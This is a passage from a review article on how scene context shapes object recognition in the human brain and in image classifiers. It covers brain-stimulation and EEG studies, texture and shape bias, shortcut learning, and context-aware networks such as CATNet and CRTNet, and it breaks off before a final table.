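Another reviewer asked whether late stimulation of the LOC impaired recognition because the objects were blurred, rather than because they were in scenes. The LOC may need longer to process a poor image, by passing signals back and forth among its own cells. This is plausible, because brain activity distinguishes partly hidden objects much later than fully visible ones. Wischnewski and Peelen accept that their experiment cannot exclude this explanation. They think it unlikely because a 2017 study found that LOC activity distinguished the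 same blurred objects better with a scene than without one, so the scene must have supplied extra information. A more direct test would be to stimulate the LOC while people look at blurred objects on a grey background, provided the objects were clear enough to recognise fairly often.

Attention could also explain part of the result if a scene draws people's attention to the object. In the 2017 experiment, people watched for occasional numbers, but they also had to memorise the objects, so they had a reason to attend to them. Later work makes this explanation less likely. *The Neural Basis of Visual Search in Scene Context* (Peelen, 2025) reports that scenes improve the information these areas carry about objects even when the objects are irrelevant to the task.

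### Other kinds of context

Peelen's review also describes how expectations can change activity in the object areas before any object appears. In one study, people prepared to look for a melon or a box at a distance of either 1.5 or 3 metres. On half the trials, no object appeared. Activity in the object areas still resembled the response to the expected object, and it best matched the response to a picture of the object at the size it would have had at that distance. Expectation alone may have been enough to produce this activity because the instructions specified a particular object, unlike the scenes in the 2017 experiment.

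Gayet, Gandolfo and Peelen (2024), in *Object-selective cortex incorporates predictions from scene context to aid object recognition*, edited photographs so that an object's size either suited its distance or did not. People recognised objects of the right size more easily, and activity in the object areas distinguished these objects better. Stimulating the LOC from 160 milliseconds removed the advantage. This extends the 2017 result, because the scene indicated how large a car should look at a given spot as well as making some categories likely.

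Neighbouring objects seem to help recognition sooner than scenes do. Quek, Theodorou and Peelen (2023), in *The timecourse of inter-object contextual facilitation*, briefly showed 34 people faint silhouettes hidden in visual noise, singly or in pairs such as a bottle and a glass or a table and a chair. Half the objects would fit in a shoebox and half were furniture, but their size on the screen varied independently of their real size. A viewer therefore had to recognise a silhouette, at least roughly, to know the object's real size. EEG patterns contained information about real size from about 200 milliseconds when the objects were in pairs, and this information was stronger than for single objects.

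Quek and colleagues suggested that other objects might help recognition sooner than a scene does because the same brain areas process all the objects, whereas information from a scene has to come from elsewhere. The comparison with the 2017 experiment is only rough because one experiment measured objects' real size and the other measured whether they were alive.

Some effects of experience appear even earlier. Wardle and Baker describe EEG evidence that, after only 140 milliseconds, the brain responds differently to objects in their usual part of the visual field, such as a hat in the upper half. That is probably too early for the kind of feedback found in the 2017 experiment. Expectations about where objects appear may instead be built into the connections that carry the first signals, much as Morton proposed that common words have permanently lower thresholds.

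Objects can also help people recognise scenes. Brandman and Peelen (2023), in *Objects sharpen visual scene representations*, blurred indoor and outdoor scenes until they were hard to categorise, then added a clear object. At around 300 milliseconds, the MEG patterns became more like those for clear scenes. Scenes had helped with blurred objects at about the same time. Rutkowska then found that stimulating the LOC impaired people's recognition of ambiguous scenes, but could not establish when the LOC contributed. In a separate experiment, she found no reliable difference in how fast people processed scenes and objects after allowing for people trading accuracy for speed.

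### A first pass, then feedback

These experiments suggest that recognition starts with a first pass, in which signals travel from the early visual cortex to the LOC within about 200 milliseconds. The features of a clear object are usually enough to identify it, but if the object is blurred, the first pass leaves several candidates. The OPA extracts information about the scene during the same period, and about 100 milliseconds later the LOC uses this information to favour one of the candidates. The process resembles the feedback from words to letters in the interactive activation model. Nobody has established whether the OPA sends the information to the LOC directly or through other areas.

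Feedback probably helps the brain recognize clear objects too. Wischnewski and Peelen had predicted that the early visual cortex would receive feedback at 160 to 200 milliseconds mainly when people had to separate an object from a scene. Instead, stimulating it at that time impaired recognition of clear objects on grey backgrounds and had no reliable effect on blurred objects in scenes. They suggest that an object's outline, such as a squirrel's, helps the brain interpret small details like its eyes. The blurred objects lacked these details. They proposed this explanation after seeing the result, so it needs a separate test.

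The timing also does not show that using context requires feedback. Rutkowska gave people and a neural network pictures in which an object could help to identify an ambiguous scene. The network's signals travel only forwards, from the image to the label. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from people's, whether the background was intact, scrambled or blank. Engineers have built networks with feedback modelled on the brain, but a single forward pass may be enough for pictures like these.

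## Tests of what image classifiers rely on

The brain appears to rely on an object's surroundings mainly when the image of the object alone could show several things. Image classifiers can use surroundings too, but their accuracy does not show when they do so or which features of the object they use. Researchers have therefore tested classifiers on altered pictures, such as objects without their usual texture or backgrounds without their objects. Most classifiers in the early tests were convolutional networks from 2012 to 2015, trained on ImageNet photographs. Newer models do much better on some of the tests.

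### Why accuracy on ordinary photographs is not enough

Suppose an engineer tests two programs on 100 photographs of boats and 100 of cars. Water appears in 95 of the boat photographs and five of the car photographs. One program detects only water and answers "boat" whenever it finds some, so it is right 190 times out of 200, or 95%. The other responds only to hulls and wheels and scores lower, at 93%. But if the engineer tests both programs on boats on trailers and cars beside a lake, the water detector gets every picture wrong, while the other program does about as well as before.

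In this example water is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training images but fails when conditions change. Shortcut learning is training that leaves a program dependent on such cues. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues popularised the term in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020).

Ordinary test scores do not reveal shortcuts because engineers usually make the test set by holding back some of the photographs they collected for training. Water therefore appears with boats about as often in the test as in training, and adding more photographs from the same collection doesn't change that. To reveal the shortcut, the engineer has to break the link between the cue and the label, for example by testing the classifier on photographs of boats on land.

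Under Bayes' rule, it is reasonable for a program to use water as evidence for a boat when the picture is unclear. This becomes a problem if the program gives water too much weight, or if it is used in a new place where boats are often on land.

### Outlines, silhouettes and scrambled shapes

*Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (Baker, Lu and colleagues, 2018) tested AlexNet, which has eight layers, and VGG-19, which has 19. For each picture, these networks divide a probability of 100% among 1,000 labels. The pictures showed objects on plain backgrounds, so the networks had to rely on the objects themselves.

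Neither VGG-19 nor AlexNet ranked the right label first for any of 40 outline drawings, which people named without difficulty. The right label was among VGG-19's top five for two drawings and AlexNet's for one. "Envelope" ranked first or second for 14 of the 40, probably because some training photographs showed white envelopes with thin black writing.

The networks did better with black silhouettes. VGG-19 had the right label in its top five for 20 out of 40, and AlexNet for 15. When Baker and colleagues reduced the same silhouettes to outlines, the score fell to three, even though the shapes were identical. Colour also mattered. Only seven white silhouettes on black and nine red ones on white got the right label, and the top five for a red cannon included "fire engine".

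Baker and colleagues suspected that the networks were using short stretches of an object's edge and ignoring how the pieces fit together. To test this, they rearranged the parts of six silhouettes that VGG-19 had labelled correctly, including a camel and a violin. They also made versions that kept the overall shape but had a sawtooth edge. Two groups of ten students saw the silhouettes for one second each and wrote down what each one showed.

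| Silhouettes | VGG-19, right label in top five | Students' correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 6 of 6 | 97% |
| Parts rearranged | 5 of 6 | 28% |
| Jagged edge | 0 of 6 | 92% |

The students' score for intact silhouettes comes from 24 other objects. VGG-19 missed only one rearranged silhouette, a shirt, and its top five labels for it included "sweatshirt".

The jagged silhouettes are better evidence than the ones cut into pieces. A jagged camel is clearly a camel, and VGG-19 failed to recognize any of the six jagged pictures. It is debatable whether "camel" is the right answer for a camel in pieces, and the students all remarked that those pictures did not really show the object. Both tests used only six silhouettes, which Baker and colleagues chose because VGG-19 had recognized them in their original form.

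Singer, Seeliger and Hebart (2020), in *The representation of object drawings and sketches in deep convolutional neural networks*, found that some of the problem lay in the last layers of such networks. They used photographs, line drawings and rough sketches of the same 42 objects. People recognised nearly all of them, but VGG-16, a close relative of VGG-19, did well only on the photographs. Its middle layers still represented the photographs and drawings similarly. They kept the early and middle layers fixed and retrained the rest on about 50 drawings for each ImageNet label. The network then recognised line drawings about as well as photographs, but still did badly on the sketches.

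*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) shows how much models now differ, using pairs of images generated from the same 16 square patches. The patches might form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A model gets credit only if it labels both images correctly, which would happen less than 2% of the time by chance. A model that ignores arrangement cannot do well, because the patches in the two images are identical.

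Doshi and colleagues tested 86 models. ResNet-50, a convolutional network from 2015, scored 17%, and a vision transformer trained on labelled photographs scored 24%. SigLIP, a transformer that learns by matching images to text, as CLIP does, scored 78%, although the two transformers were about equally accurate on ImageNet. The best models came close to the human score. So Baker and colleagues' conclusion that networks have no access to overall shape fits the networks they tested better than it fits the best recent ones.

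Doshi and colleagues also investigated how DINOv2, a transformer trained on images without labels, combines the patches. The model's score dropped sharply when they let each patch in a middle layer exchange information only with its near neighbours, but hardly changed when they allowed exchange only with more distant patches. The model seems to recognise the wolf by relating distant parts of the image to each other.

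### Texture against shape

In photographs, an object's texture and shape usually indicate the same label. Robert Geirhos and colleagues separated them in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019). They used a program that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, and could produce, for example, a cat with an elephant's skin. They made 1,280 such pictures from 16 classes of object and recorded whether people and networks gave the label of the shape or of the texture. They then calculated each one's shape bias:

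shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Shape bias was about 96% for people and 22% for ResNet-50. Many researchers concluded that convolutional networks recognise objects mainly by texture.

Two later papers dispute the method. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) points out that the repainting program covers the background too, so the elephant skin fills the whole picture while the cat's shape occupies only part of it. People also answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of the classes, which may have encouraged them to judge by shape.

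Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, object to the formula for shape bias. A model that gets 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures right has the same shape bias as one that gets 80% and 20%, although the second recognises far more of both. The measured shape bias also depends on which labels researchers allow. When convolutional networks could use all their labels, they gave the right shape for 4% of the pictures on average and the right texture for 21%, a shape bias of about 16%. Most of their answers matched neither. With only the test's own labels, they got 20% of the shapes and 30% of the textures right, a shape bias of 40%.

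Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time. They disrupted shape by cutting photographs into nine or 36 squares and shuffling them, and reduced texture by smoothing surfaces while keeping the edges. The table shows people's and models' accuracy on the altered photographs as a share of their accuracy on the originals.

| | Nine squares shuffled | 36 squares shuffled | Texture smoothed |
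|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% |
| CLIP, vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% |

The basic ResNet-50 kept most of its accuracy with large squares but lost most of it with small ones. This fits Baker and colleagues' idea that such networks depend on local shape, such as the curve of a handle, because large squares leave these parts whole and small ones break them up. Better training of the same network removed much of the weakness, so the design alone did not cause it. CLIP was the closest to people.

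The table gives weaker support to the claim that texture matters little. By Burgert and colleagues' own measures, this kind of smoothing removed only about half of the texture, while shuffling 36 squares removed about 80% of the shape information. A network that lost a fifth of its accuracy with about half the texture still present may depend on texture quite heavily.

Training with language guidance appears to reduce networks' dependence on texture. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard networks still mostly classified images by texture when it conflicted with shape, while networks trained with language guidance relied clearly more on shape. The claim that convolutional networks are texture-biased is therefore too broad, but some networks trained only on labelled photographs still have the bias.

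### Minimal images

People can sometimes recognise an object from a very small piece of a photograph. In *Atoms Of Recognition In Human And Computer Vision*, Ullman, Assif and colleagues looked for the smallest such pieces in 10 greyscale pictures. If at least half the viewers recognised a piece, the researchers cropped it slightly or lowered its resolution to make five reduced versions, then tested those on other people. They continued until they found a piece that at least 50% of viewers recognised but whose five reduced versions all fell below 50%, which they called a minimal image. About 14,000 people took part online, and nobody viewed more than one piece of the same picture.

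Recognition fell abruptly, by an average of 57 percentage points, between a minimal image and the least recognised of its reduced versions. The computer models of the time, including a convolutional network, recognised the minimal images less well than people did, and their recognition dropped much less when the images were reduced. Ullman and colleagues concluded that people use features that the models lacked. They also suggested that the brain forms a rough list of candidates and then checks the image for the details each one should have. This resembles the feedback that Wischnewski and Peelen proposed for blurred objects.

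The comparison was unfair to the machines because people had chosen which pieces to test. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* describes a search that used a convolutional network, BagNet-33, to choose the pieces instead. The network's probability for the correct label fell by 0.99 on average between the smallest piece it recognised and the highest-scoring reduced version of that piece. On the pieces that people had chosen, the average drop was 0.14 for machines and 0.71 for people, by a slightly different measure from the 57 points above.

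The network's 0.99 and the human figure measure different things, so they don't show that the network's recognition is more abrupt than a person's. The 0.99 is a change in one network's output probability, which can easily go from nearly 1 to nearly 0. The human figure is a change in the share of people who answered correctly, which is smaller if people differ about which piece is the last they can recognise. The search does show that networks have minimal images too.

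According to *On the Minimal Recognizable Image Patch* (2020), people usually could not recognise the smallest patches that a specialised network could classify. *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a slight change to the visible region can make a network fail in many parts of a picture, whereas people are this sensitive to such changes only when they can see very little of the object. The networks in these studies date from 2021 or earlier, so the results are poor evidence about how current models handle small pieces of a picture.

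### Machine recognition of sketches

Sketches are a useful test because they have almost no texture, colour or background. The standard test is still the 250 categories of amateur sketches that Eitz and colleagues collected, on which people scored 73%. These are the scores of three well-known systems:

| Year | System | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Hand-designed features | 56% |
| 2015 | Sketch-a-Net | 74.9% |
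| By 2017 | Improved Sketch-a-Net | 77.95% |

*Sequential Dual Deep Learning with Shape and Texture Features for Sketch Recognition* (2017) lists the Sketch-a-Net scores and reports 68.6% for a version of AlexNet trained on sketches, so AlexNet's design could handle sketches reasonably well when trained on them. Its highest score is 85.1%, for a system that added a recurrent network to AlexNet. But in 2023, Tang and Ley's *Degraded Polygons Raise Fundamental Questions of Neural Network Perception* gave 77.69% as the competitive score on the collection, so these published figures do not show a clear improvement after 2017.

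The title of the 2015 paper *Sketch-a-Net that Beats Humans* overstates how well the network understood drawings. The network had learned from thousands of labelled sketches in the same collection used to test it, so it could learn how that collection used overlapping labels such as "seagull" and "flying bird", while people had to guess.

Newer systems mostly use drawings from *Quick, Draw!*, an online game that has produced about 50 million drawings. *InkFM* (2025) reports 88.3% accuracy for Sketch-BERT, a program that processes a drawing as a series of pen strokes, and higher accuracy for Google's handwriting model InkFM after further training on the task. *SketchMamba* (2026) reports 94.9% with 58 categories. The model reached 90% of its final accuracy by the time 70% of the sketch was complete. These scores are not comparable with those in the table, because the drawings are different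 and 58 categories leave fewer possible wrong answers than 250.

*SEA* (2026) measured the average probability that a recognition model gave to the correct label for a sketch. It was 0.62 for the 2012 sketches, 0.29 for *Quick, Draw!*, which has many incomplete sketches, and 0.86 for CommonSketch, a newer set of well-formed drawings. The 0.86 is a large improvement on 2018, when AlexNet and VGG-19 almost never recognised an outline drawing, but models still need clear drawings.

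Programs can also rely on different parts of a drawing than people do. Tang and Ley trained networks to recognise regular polygons, then erased parts of the lines. Three of the four networks did worse when the middles of the sides were missing than when the corners were. Biederman had found the opposite in people who briefly saw drawings of objects. However, the polygons were simpler than Biederman's drawings, and Tang and Ley did not test people on the polygons.

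### Backgrounds without objects

*Object Recognition with and without Objects* (Zhu, Xie and Yuille, 2016) tested how much an object's surroundings reveal about it. The researchers trained separate copies of AlexNet on ImageNet photographs with the objects blacked out, on the objects alone, and on whole photographs. They removed or kept a rectangle around each object, so the object pictures still included a little background. The table shows each network's accuracy on each kind of picture. With 1,000 possible labels, chance accuracy is 0.1%.

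| Tested on | Trained on whole photographs | Trained on objects | Trained on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole photographs | 58.2% | 33.4% | 4.3% |
| Objects | 50.7% | 60.8% | 1.7% |
| Backgrounds | 3.8% | 1.4% | 14.4% |

A network trained on backgrounds, with no part of the object visible, was right 14.4% of the time, or 144 times the chance rate. The network trained on whole photographs was right only 3.8% of the time on the same backgrounds, which suggests that ordinary training had not taught it to use all the information there. But the 3.8% figure probably underestimates its use of context, since it had not been trained on images with a large black rectangle covering the object.

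The network trained on objects did slightly better on objects (60.8%) than the ordinary network did on whole photographs (58.2%), even though it had fewer than half as many training pictures. Its accuracy fell to 33.4% on whole photographs, so backgrounds can still affect a network that has learned nothing about them, because they can contain patterns that raise the score of a wrong label. The objects in whole photographs were also smaller than those it had trained on, which may have contributed to the drop.

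Zhu and colleagues then merged the 1,000 labels into 127, for example by giving many breeds of dog a single label, and tested volunteers who had learned the labels. AlexNet classified 41.7% of backgrounds correctly, and people 18.4%. People classified 81.3% of objects correctly, and AlexNet 75.3%.

The network's large advantage on backgrounds does not show that it understood scenes better than people do. It had trained on about 289,000 backgrounds from the same collection, so it could learn photographers' habits as well as where things are found, while people had only their general experience of the world. Merging the labels probably also left some with many more pictures than others, and the network could learn which labels were common. The volunteers viewed 256 pictures that covered all 127 labels, so guessing the common ones would have helped them less.

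Other objects in a picture can also make recognition worse. Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, tested six networks on photographs that people had taken at home with objects in unusual positions and places. The networks were roughly 20 to 30 percentage points more accurate on crops around the object than on whole photographs. In one example, accuracy on bananas rose from 27% to 70%. Some answers marked wrong on whole photographs may have correctly named something else in the picture, since the test accepted only one label for each. Cropping also made the object larger. Even with crops, the networks did much worse than they had on ImageNet.

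### Swapped backgrounds and pasted objects

Removing a background shows what information it contained, but testing whether a classifier uses that information when the object is also present requires swapping the background. In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues cut the objects out of ImageNet pictures in nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and fish, and placed them on backgrounds from the same class or from a random one. The difference between a classifier's scores on the two kinds of background measures how much it depends on a suitable one. The method is much like Davenport and Potter's experiment with the zebra in the living room.

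Classifiers did worse on random backgrounds. When the researchers chose the most misleading background for each object, they could make a model mislabel up to about 88% of the objects it had otherwise labelled correctly. This is a worst case, because few real photographs would have such misleading backgrounds. More accurate models tended to depend on backgrounds less.

Doshi and colleagues used the same pictures in 2025 and found that models that were better at telling the wolf from the elephant also tended to rely more on the object than on the background (a correlation of 0.76, where 1 would be a perfect match). The correlation with shape bias was only 0.32. Recent models vary widely in how much they depend on backgrounds, and those that make the best use of an object's overall shape tend to depend on them least.

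In *The Elephant in the Room* (2018), Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos tested object detectors, which locate and label the things in a picture. They cut an elephant out of one photograph and pasted it at various positions in a picture of a living room. At some positions, the detector missed the elephant or mislabelled it, for example as a chair. Adding the elephant also made the detector change the labels of other objects, including some the elephant did not touch, and miss some objects it had found before.

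A low prior for elephants in living rooms could explain why the detector missed a blurred elephant, but not why it missed a clear one. It explains the effect on the other objects even less well, since an elephant by the sofa gives little reason to doubt that there is a cup on the table. The detector may have based each label on features from a wide area of the picture, so that some of the elephant's features contributed to the cup's label. The artificial edges of the pasted image may also have interfered with detection.

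Recent evidence on detecting everyday objects is more encouraging, though it comes from unedited photographs. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) compared descriptions of scenes by vision-language models from the past decade. All the models recognised objects well in ordinary photographs. On a harder set, recognition errors became less common over time but did not disappear. In one scene, Google's Gemini described a lamp as a second gun. The first gun may have made another seem likely, although one example can't establish that.

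### How people's use of context differs

People also use surroundings, as Palmer's kitchen experiment and Davenport and Potter's experiments with photographs showed, but they get much more from the object itself than these networks do. They recognised outlines and jagged silhouettes that VGG-19 failed to recognise, and they did better than AlexNet on objects without backgrounds. In Bayesian terms, context has little effect when the evidence from the object is strong. A network that gets weak evidence from an object's shape will therefore be more easily influenced by the background, even if it gives the background no more weight than a person would.

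The older networks also used cues indiscriminately. People disregard a blank page or a uniform red surface when identifying a drawing, because it gives no information about what the drawing shows. The same cues raised VGG-19's scores for "envelope" and "fire engine". Training had adjusted the network to use any cue that predicted the label in ImageNet photographs, even if the cue was unreliable elsewhere. These classifiers did use context, but they could not detect when it had stopped being informative.

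## Recognition systems designed to use context

VGG-19 and AlexNet used backgrounds because their training happened to reward it. Other systems are designed to use context, and they differ in the stage at which they add it and how much it can change the answer. Context helps most of these systems most with small or blurred objects, as it does people. Their main problem is that the scene can also outweigh a clear view of an unusual object.

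### Naming the parts of a picture together

In 1971, the computer scientist Adolfo Guzmán proposed a way for a program to interpret drawings like those in children's colouring books. A curved outline is often ambiguous by itself, so the program would look for a set of names that fit together. Suppose one shape could be a hat or a bowl, and the shape below it a head or a ball. Only a hat on a head is a familiar pair, so the program could name both shapes even though it could not name either alone. Bar and Ullman later found no sign that people could do this with two ambiguous parts of a cartoon figure.

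*Learning from Neighboring Strokes*, by Ouyang and Davis, applied a similar idea to hand-drawn circuit diagrams and molecules. Their program combined each symbol's appearance with its relationships to its neighbours, which significantly improved recognition. Context is unusually reliable in these drawings because circuits and molecules follow strict rules about what can connect to what. *Context-based Sketch Classification* (2018) dealt with sketches of everyday scenes. Its program learned from pictures of scenes which objects occur together, and their usual relative positions and sizes. It outperformed a leading program that classified each sketched object separately.

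How much the parts of a picture can help each other depends on how clear they are. In the early 2010s, Parikh, Zitnick and Chen, in *Exploring Tiny Images*, measured this with photographs. Their program divides a photograph into regions, about seven on average, and gives each one of 21 labels, such as "cow", "road" or "boat". It scores a whole set of labels at once:

score = product over regions of P(label | appearance) × product over pairs of regions of fit(label 1, label 2)

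Two labels fit well if the training photographs often contained both, in similar positions and at similar sizes. The appearance term comes from a classifier that the researchers trained on each object separately, so that the object's surroundings could not affect the result. A constant sets how much the fit counts relative to appearance. The program uses a version of Pearl's method for passing support between units to look for the most probable label for each region. The answer is approximate because every region is connected to every other and support can travel in loops.

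In one photograph of a car on a road, a recognition system using only appearance labeled the car "cat". Adding information about which objects occur together changed the label to "building", because cats rarely occur with roads, trees and sky. Adding relative size then changed it to "car", because the region was too small to be a building beside those trees.

Parikh and colleagues tested the program on the original photographs, which were about 320 pixels wide, and on copies reduced to 32 pixels wide, in which a face might occupy four pixels. Eleven people did the same task, choosing from the same 21 labels.

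| | Original, object alone | Original, with context | 32 pixels, object alone | 32 pixels, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96% | 98% | 66% | 89% |
| Program | 86% | 89% | 65% | 78% |

Context added two or three percentage points when the image was sharp. At 32 pixels it added 23 points for people and 13 for the program, although both recognised the small objects about equally well without it. People therefore used the context better, perhaps because they had a lifetime of experience, while the program was trained on fewer than 300 photographs.

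People shown a tiny photograph with one object removed still named the missing object 67% of the time, about as often as when they saw only the object. That figure probably overstates how well people identify objects from context alone, because the outline of the missing region was still visible.

Context sometimes made the program worse. Signs often appeared near buildings, for example, but the program could not recognise buildings by their appearance at low resolution, so buildings were poor evidence for signs.

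Parikh and colleagues also examined how well a program could score without looking at the object. On their main collection of photographs, always guessing the most common label would be right 14% of the time, and guessing the most common label for the region's position would be right 30% of the time. On PASCAL, a standard collection for testing object detectors, always guessing "person" would be right 48% of the time. A program could therefore get much of its score on such a collection from photographers' habits.

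### Priors from the whole scene

Parikh and colleagues' program has to separate a picture into regions before it can use context. Antonio Torralba's method of contextual priming (2003) does not. It summarises the whole photograph as a short list of numbers that describe its coarse pattern of edges and textures, and uses them to predict whether an object is present, where it is, and how large:

P(presence, place, size | scene) = P(presence | scene) × P(place | presence, scene) × P(size | presence, place, scene)

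For a street, the method might predict that pedestrians are probably present, in a horizontal band across the middle of the picture and at a size that suits their distance. A detector then needs to search only that band at that size, which saves computation and avoids false alarms elsewhere, such as a pedestrian-shaped smudge in the sky. Vertical position is easier to predict than horizontal position, because a pedestrian on a pavement can be at the left or the right.

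Divvala and colleagues tested how much context helps a good detector. They added several kinds of context to leading detectors that used only local windows, and evaluated them on the PASCAL photographs from 2008. Context reduced the number of errors, and the remaining errors were more reasonable.

A detector has trouble learning to predict an object from its surroundings if the object is visible during training. *Deep neural networks can be improved using human-derived contextual expectations* (Katti, Peelen and Arun, 2016) suggests that a network learns the strong signal from a car at the expense of the weaker signal from the road. People, by contrast, often see roads without cars. This fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that a network trained on whole photographs could identify far fewer backgrounds than one trained on backgrounds alone.

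Katti and colleagues showed 11 people 650 photographs without any cars or people. For each one, the participants rated how likely a car or a person was to appear there, and drew a box at the most likely place and size. Their expectations were consistent. When the researchers split the participants into two groups, the groups' average ratings had a correlation of 0.94 for cars and 0.87 for people.

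The researchers then trained a model to predict these ratings from a photograph so blurred that its objects were unrecognisable. A simple classifier combined the predicted ratings with a detector's confidence to decide whether a new photograph contained a car. In effect, it used a different threshold for each setting, so it could accept a weak match on a motorway and reject a strong one in a bar.

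They tested this with AlexNet and Faster R-CNN, a network that proposes regions and labels each one. In scenes like those people had rated, accuracy for cars rose from 83.5% to 87.1% with AlexNet and from 82.4% to 86.2% with Faster R-CNN. Accuracy for people rose by 3.7 percentage points with AlexNet and 1.4 with Faster R-CNN. The gains were smaller across all kinds of scene, and Faster R-CNN gained only 0.3 points for cars. A second detector that used the outlines of cars and people instead of the ratings added only 0.4 points for cars and 0.1 for people, so the ratings supplied information that the networks lacked.

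Expectations about cars and people also helped to detect other things. With Faster R-CNN, accuracy for bicycles rose from 54.4% to 73.4%. The largest of these gains may come only partly from context. Faster R-CNN started at 43.6% for dogs, which is worse than guessing if half the scenes contained a dog. Fitting a new classifier could have improved accuracy by correcting a badly chosen threshold as well as by adding context.

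### CATNet

Katti and colleagues added context after the detector had finished. *Putting visual object recognition in context* (Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman, 2019) introduces CATNet, a network that combines the object and its surroundings while computing the label. CATNet is loosely based on human vision, which is sharp at the centre of gaze and coarse around it.

CATNet receives a photograph with a box around the object to be identified. One stream processes the contents of the box, enlarged to 400 by 400 pixels, and the other processes the whole photograph at the same size. Both use the same VGG16 network, which turns each picture into a grid of feature lists, one for each location. The following steps repeat up to eight times.

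1. The network scores each location i for relevance, using the location's features aᵢ and its own memory h from the previous step: eᵢ = A·h + B·aᵢ, where training sets A and B.
2. The softmax function turns the scores into weights αᵢ.
3. The network summarises the picture as the weighted sum of its features, z = Σ βᵢ αᵢ aᵢ, where βᵢ is a second weight that can reduce a location's influence.
4. A recurrent network, which carries its memory from one step to the next, combines the summaries of the object and the photograph, updates h, and gives a probability for each of 55 labels.

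Because h changes, the network can attend to a desk at one step and a monitor at the next. Zhang and colleagues trained the network only on ordinary photographs with full surroundings, then tested it on pictures in which they had altered the context.

They gave the same pictures to people in ten experiments, each with 80 participants. Participants saw a box marking the object's position, then the picture for 200 milliseconds, and typed a word for the object. The smallest objects covered about one degree of the visual field, roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length. People named 14% of these when they saw only the object, and 4.7 times as many when they saw the whole photograph. The largest objects were eight times as wide, and people named 67% of them without context and only 1.1 times as many with the whole photograph. For CATNet, the factors were 2.5 for the smallest objects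 and 1.05 for the largest.

Slightly blurring the surroundings did not affect people's recognition, and the benefit of context disappeared only when the blur was heavy. Cutting the photograph into four pieces and shuffling them had no effect either, but 16 pieces reduced accuracy. A texture with the same low-level statistics as the scene slightly impaired recognition. CATNet showed most of the same effects, although shuffling reduced its accuracy only with 64 pieces.

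In another experiment, people saw the surroundings first and then the object by itself, and as little as 25 milliseconds of context helped. Davenport had found no benefit from a scene shown separately, but in Davenport's experiment a mask and a half-second gap separated the scene from the object. Zhang and colleagues also used small objects, which people needed more help to recognise.

The researchers compared CATNet with DeepLab, which labels every pixel in an image, and YOLO3, which finds and labels objects. They had to adapt both to the task. The table gives average accuracy in four of the experiments.

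| | Object size varied | Context blurred | Context shuffled | Background swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 58% | 47% | 48% | 43% |
| CATNet | 48% | 42% | 41% | 44% |
| DeepLab | 52% | 37% | 38% | 39% |
| YOLO3 | 26% | 13% | 13% | 19% |

CATNet was the best network in three of these four, but DeepLab did better when only the object's size varied. Some of CATNet's advantage probably came from magnification. It received an enlarged copy of each small object, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the other networks had trouble with small objects partly because they handled changes of scale poorly. People had a harder task than the networks in one respect, because they could type any word while the networks chose from 55 labels.

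To test which parts of CATNet mattered, the researchers started with a plain VGG16 and added one part at a time. The plain network did little better than chance, which is unsurprising because it had no information about which object in the photograph to name. Adding attention improved performance greatly, and adding the second stream and the recurrent network improved it further.

### CRTNet

CATNet has no direct way to ignore misleading surroundings. In *When Pigs Fly*, Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tried to provide one with a network called CRTNet. Like CATNet, it has one stream for the object and one for the whole picture, but the streams use separate networks, so they can learn different features.

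CRTNet averages the object's features into a single list of numbers and represents the picture as 49 more lists, one for each square of a seven-by-seven grid. It adds a position code to each list so that it can learn, for instance, that a monitor is usually above a keyboard. In each of six layers, the network then compares the object's list with the other 49, weights them by relevance, and adds the weighted result to the object's list. The final list gives probabilities that reflect both the object and its context.

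A second classifier uses the object alone. The network also estimates a confidence p, between 0 and 1, that this second classifier is right, and combines the two:

final probability = p × (probability from the object alone) + (1 − p) × (probability from object and context)

Suppose an image shows a mailbox in a kitchen. A model gives "mailbox" a probability of 90% from the object alone and 20% from the object and context together. It then averages the two, with weight p on the first. If the object is clear and p is 0.9, the final probability is 83%, but if the image is blurred and p is 0.3, it is 41%. Bayes' rule multiplies the evidence instead of averaging it, but it also gives context less influence over clear objects.

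CRTNet's confidence depends only on the object's image, so it can indicate that an object is easy to recognise, but not that the scene around it is misleading. CRTNet was also trained on ordinary photographs, in which the surroundings rarely mislead, so it had few examples from which to learn to discount them.

Bomatter and colleagues used a program that simulates household scenes to make 15,773 test pictures of objects in seven virtual apartments. This let them break one rule at a time, as Biederman and colleagues had done with line drawings. Some objects floated 25 centimetres above their usual surface, some were two to four times their normal size, and others were in unlikely places, such as a microwave in a bathroom. Other pictures had normal, plain grey or noisy surroundings.

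People recognised objects more accurately with normal surroundings than with none, especially when the objects were small. Breaking any of the rules reduced people's accuracy. Enlarging an object made it harder to recognise than in a normal scene, even though larger objects are usually easier. Small objects that floated in unlikely places were much harder to recognise than the same objects with no surroundings. Normal surroundings improved CRTNet's accuracy by 4%, and breaking the same rules reduced it.

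Across 12 combinations of object size and context, CRTNet's accuracy correlated with people's at 0.89, compared with 0.73 for Faster R-CNN and 0.36 for CATNet. But the correlation was also 0.89 when only CRTNet's classifier for the object alone was used, so the match is poor evidence that the network uses context as people do. Half of the combinations had small objects and half had large ones, so much of the match may reflect only that small objects are harder for both people and networks.

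Zhang and colleagues' experiments with pasted photographs are better evidence about context. The table shows how accurately the smallest objects were recognized in their original photograph, pasted onto a consistent background, pasted onto an inconsistent background, and without a background. DenseNet, a convolutional network, always received only the contents of the box.

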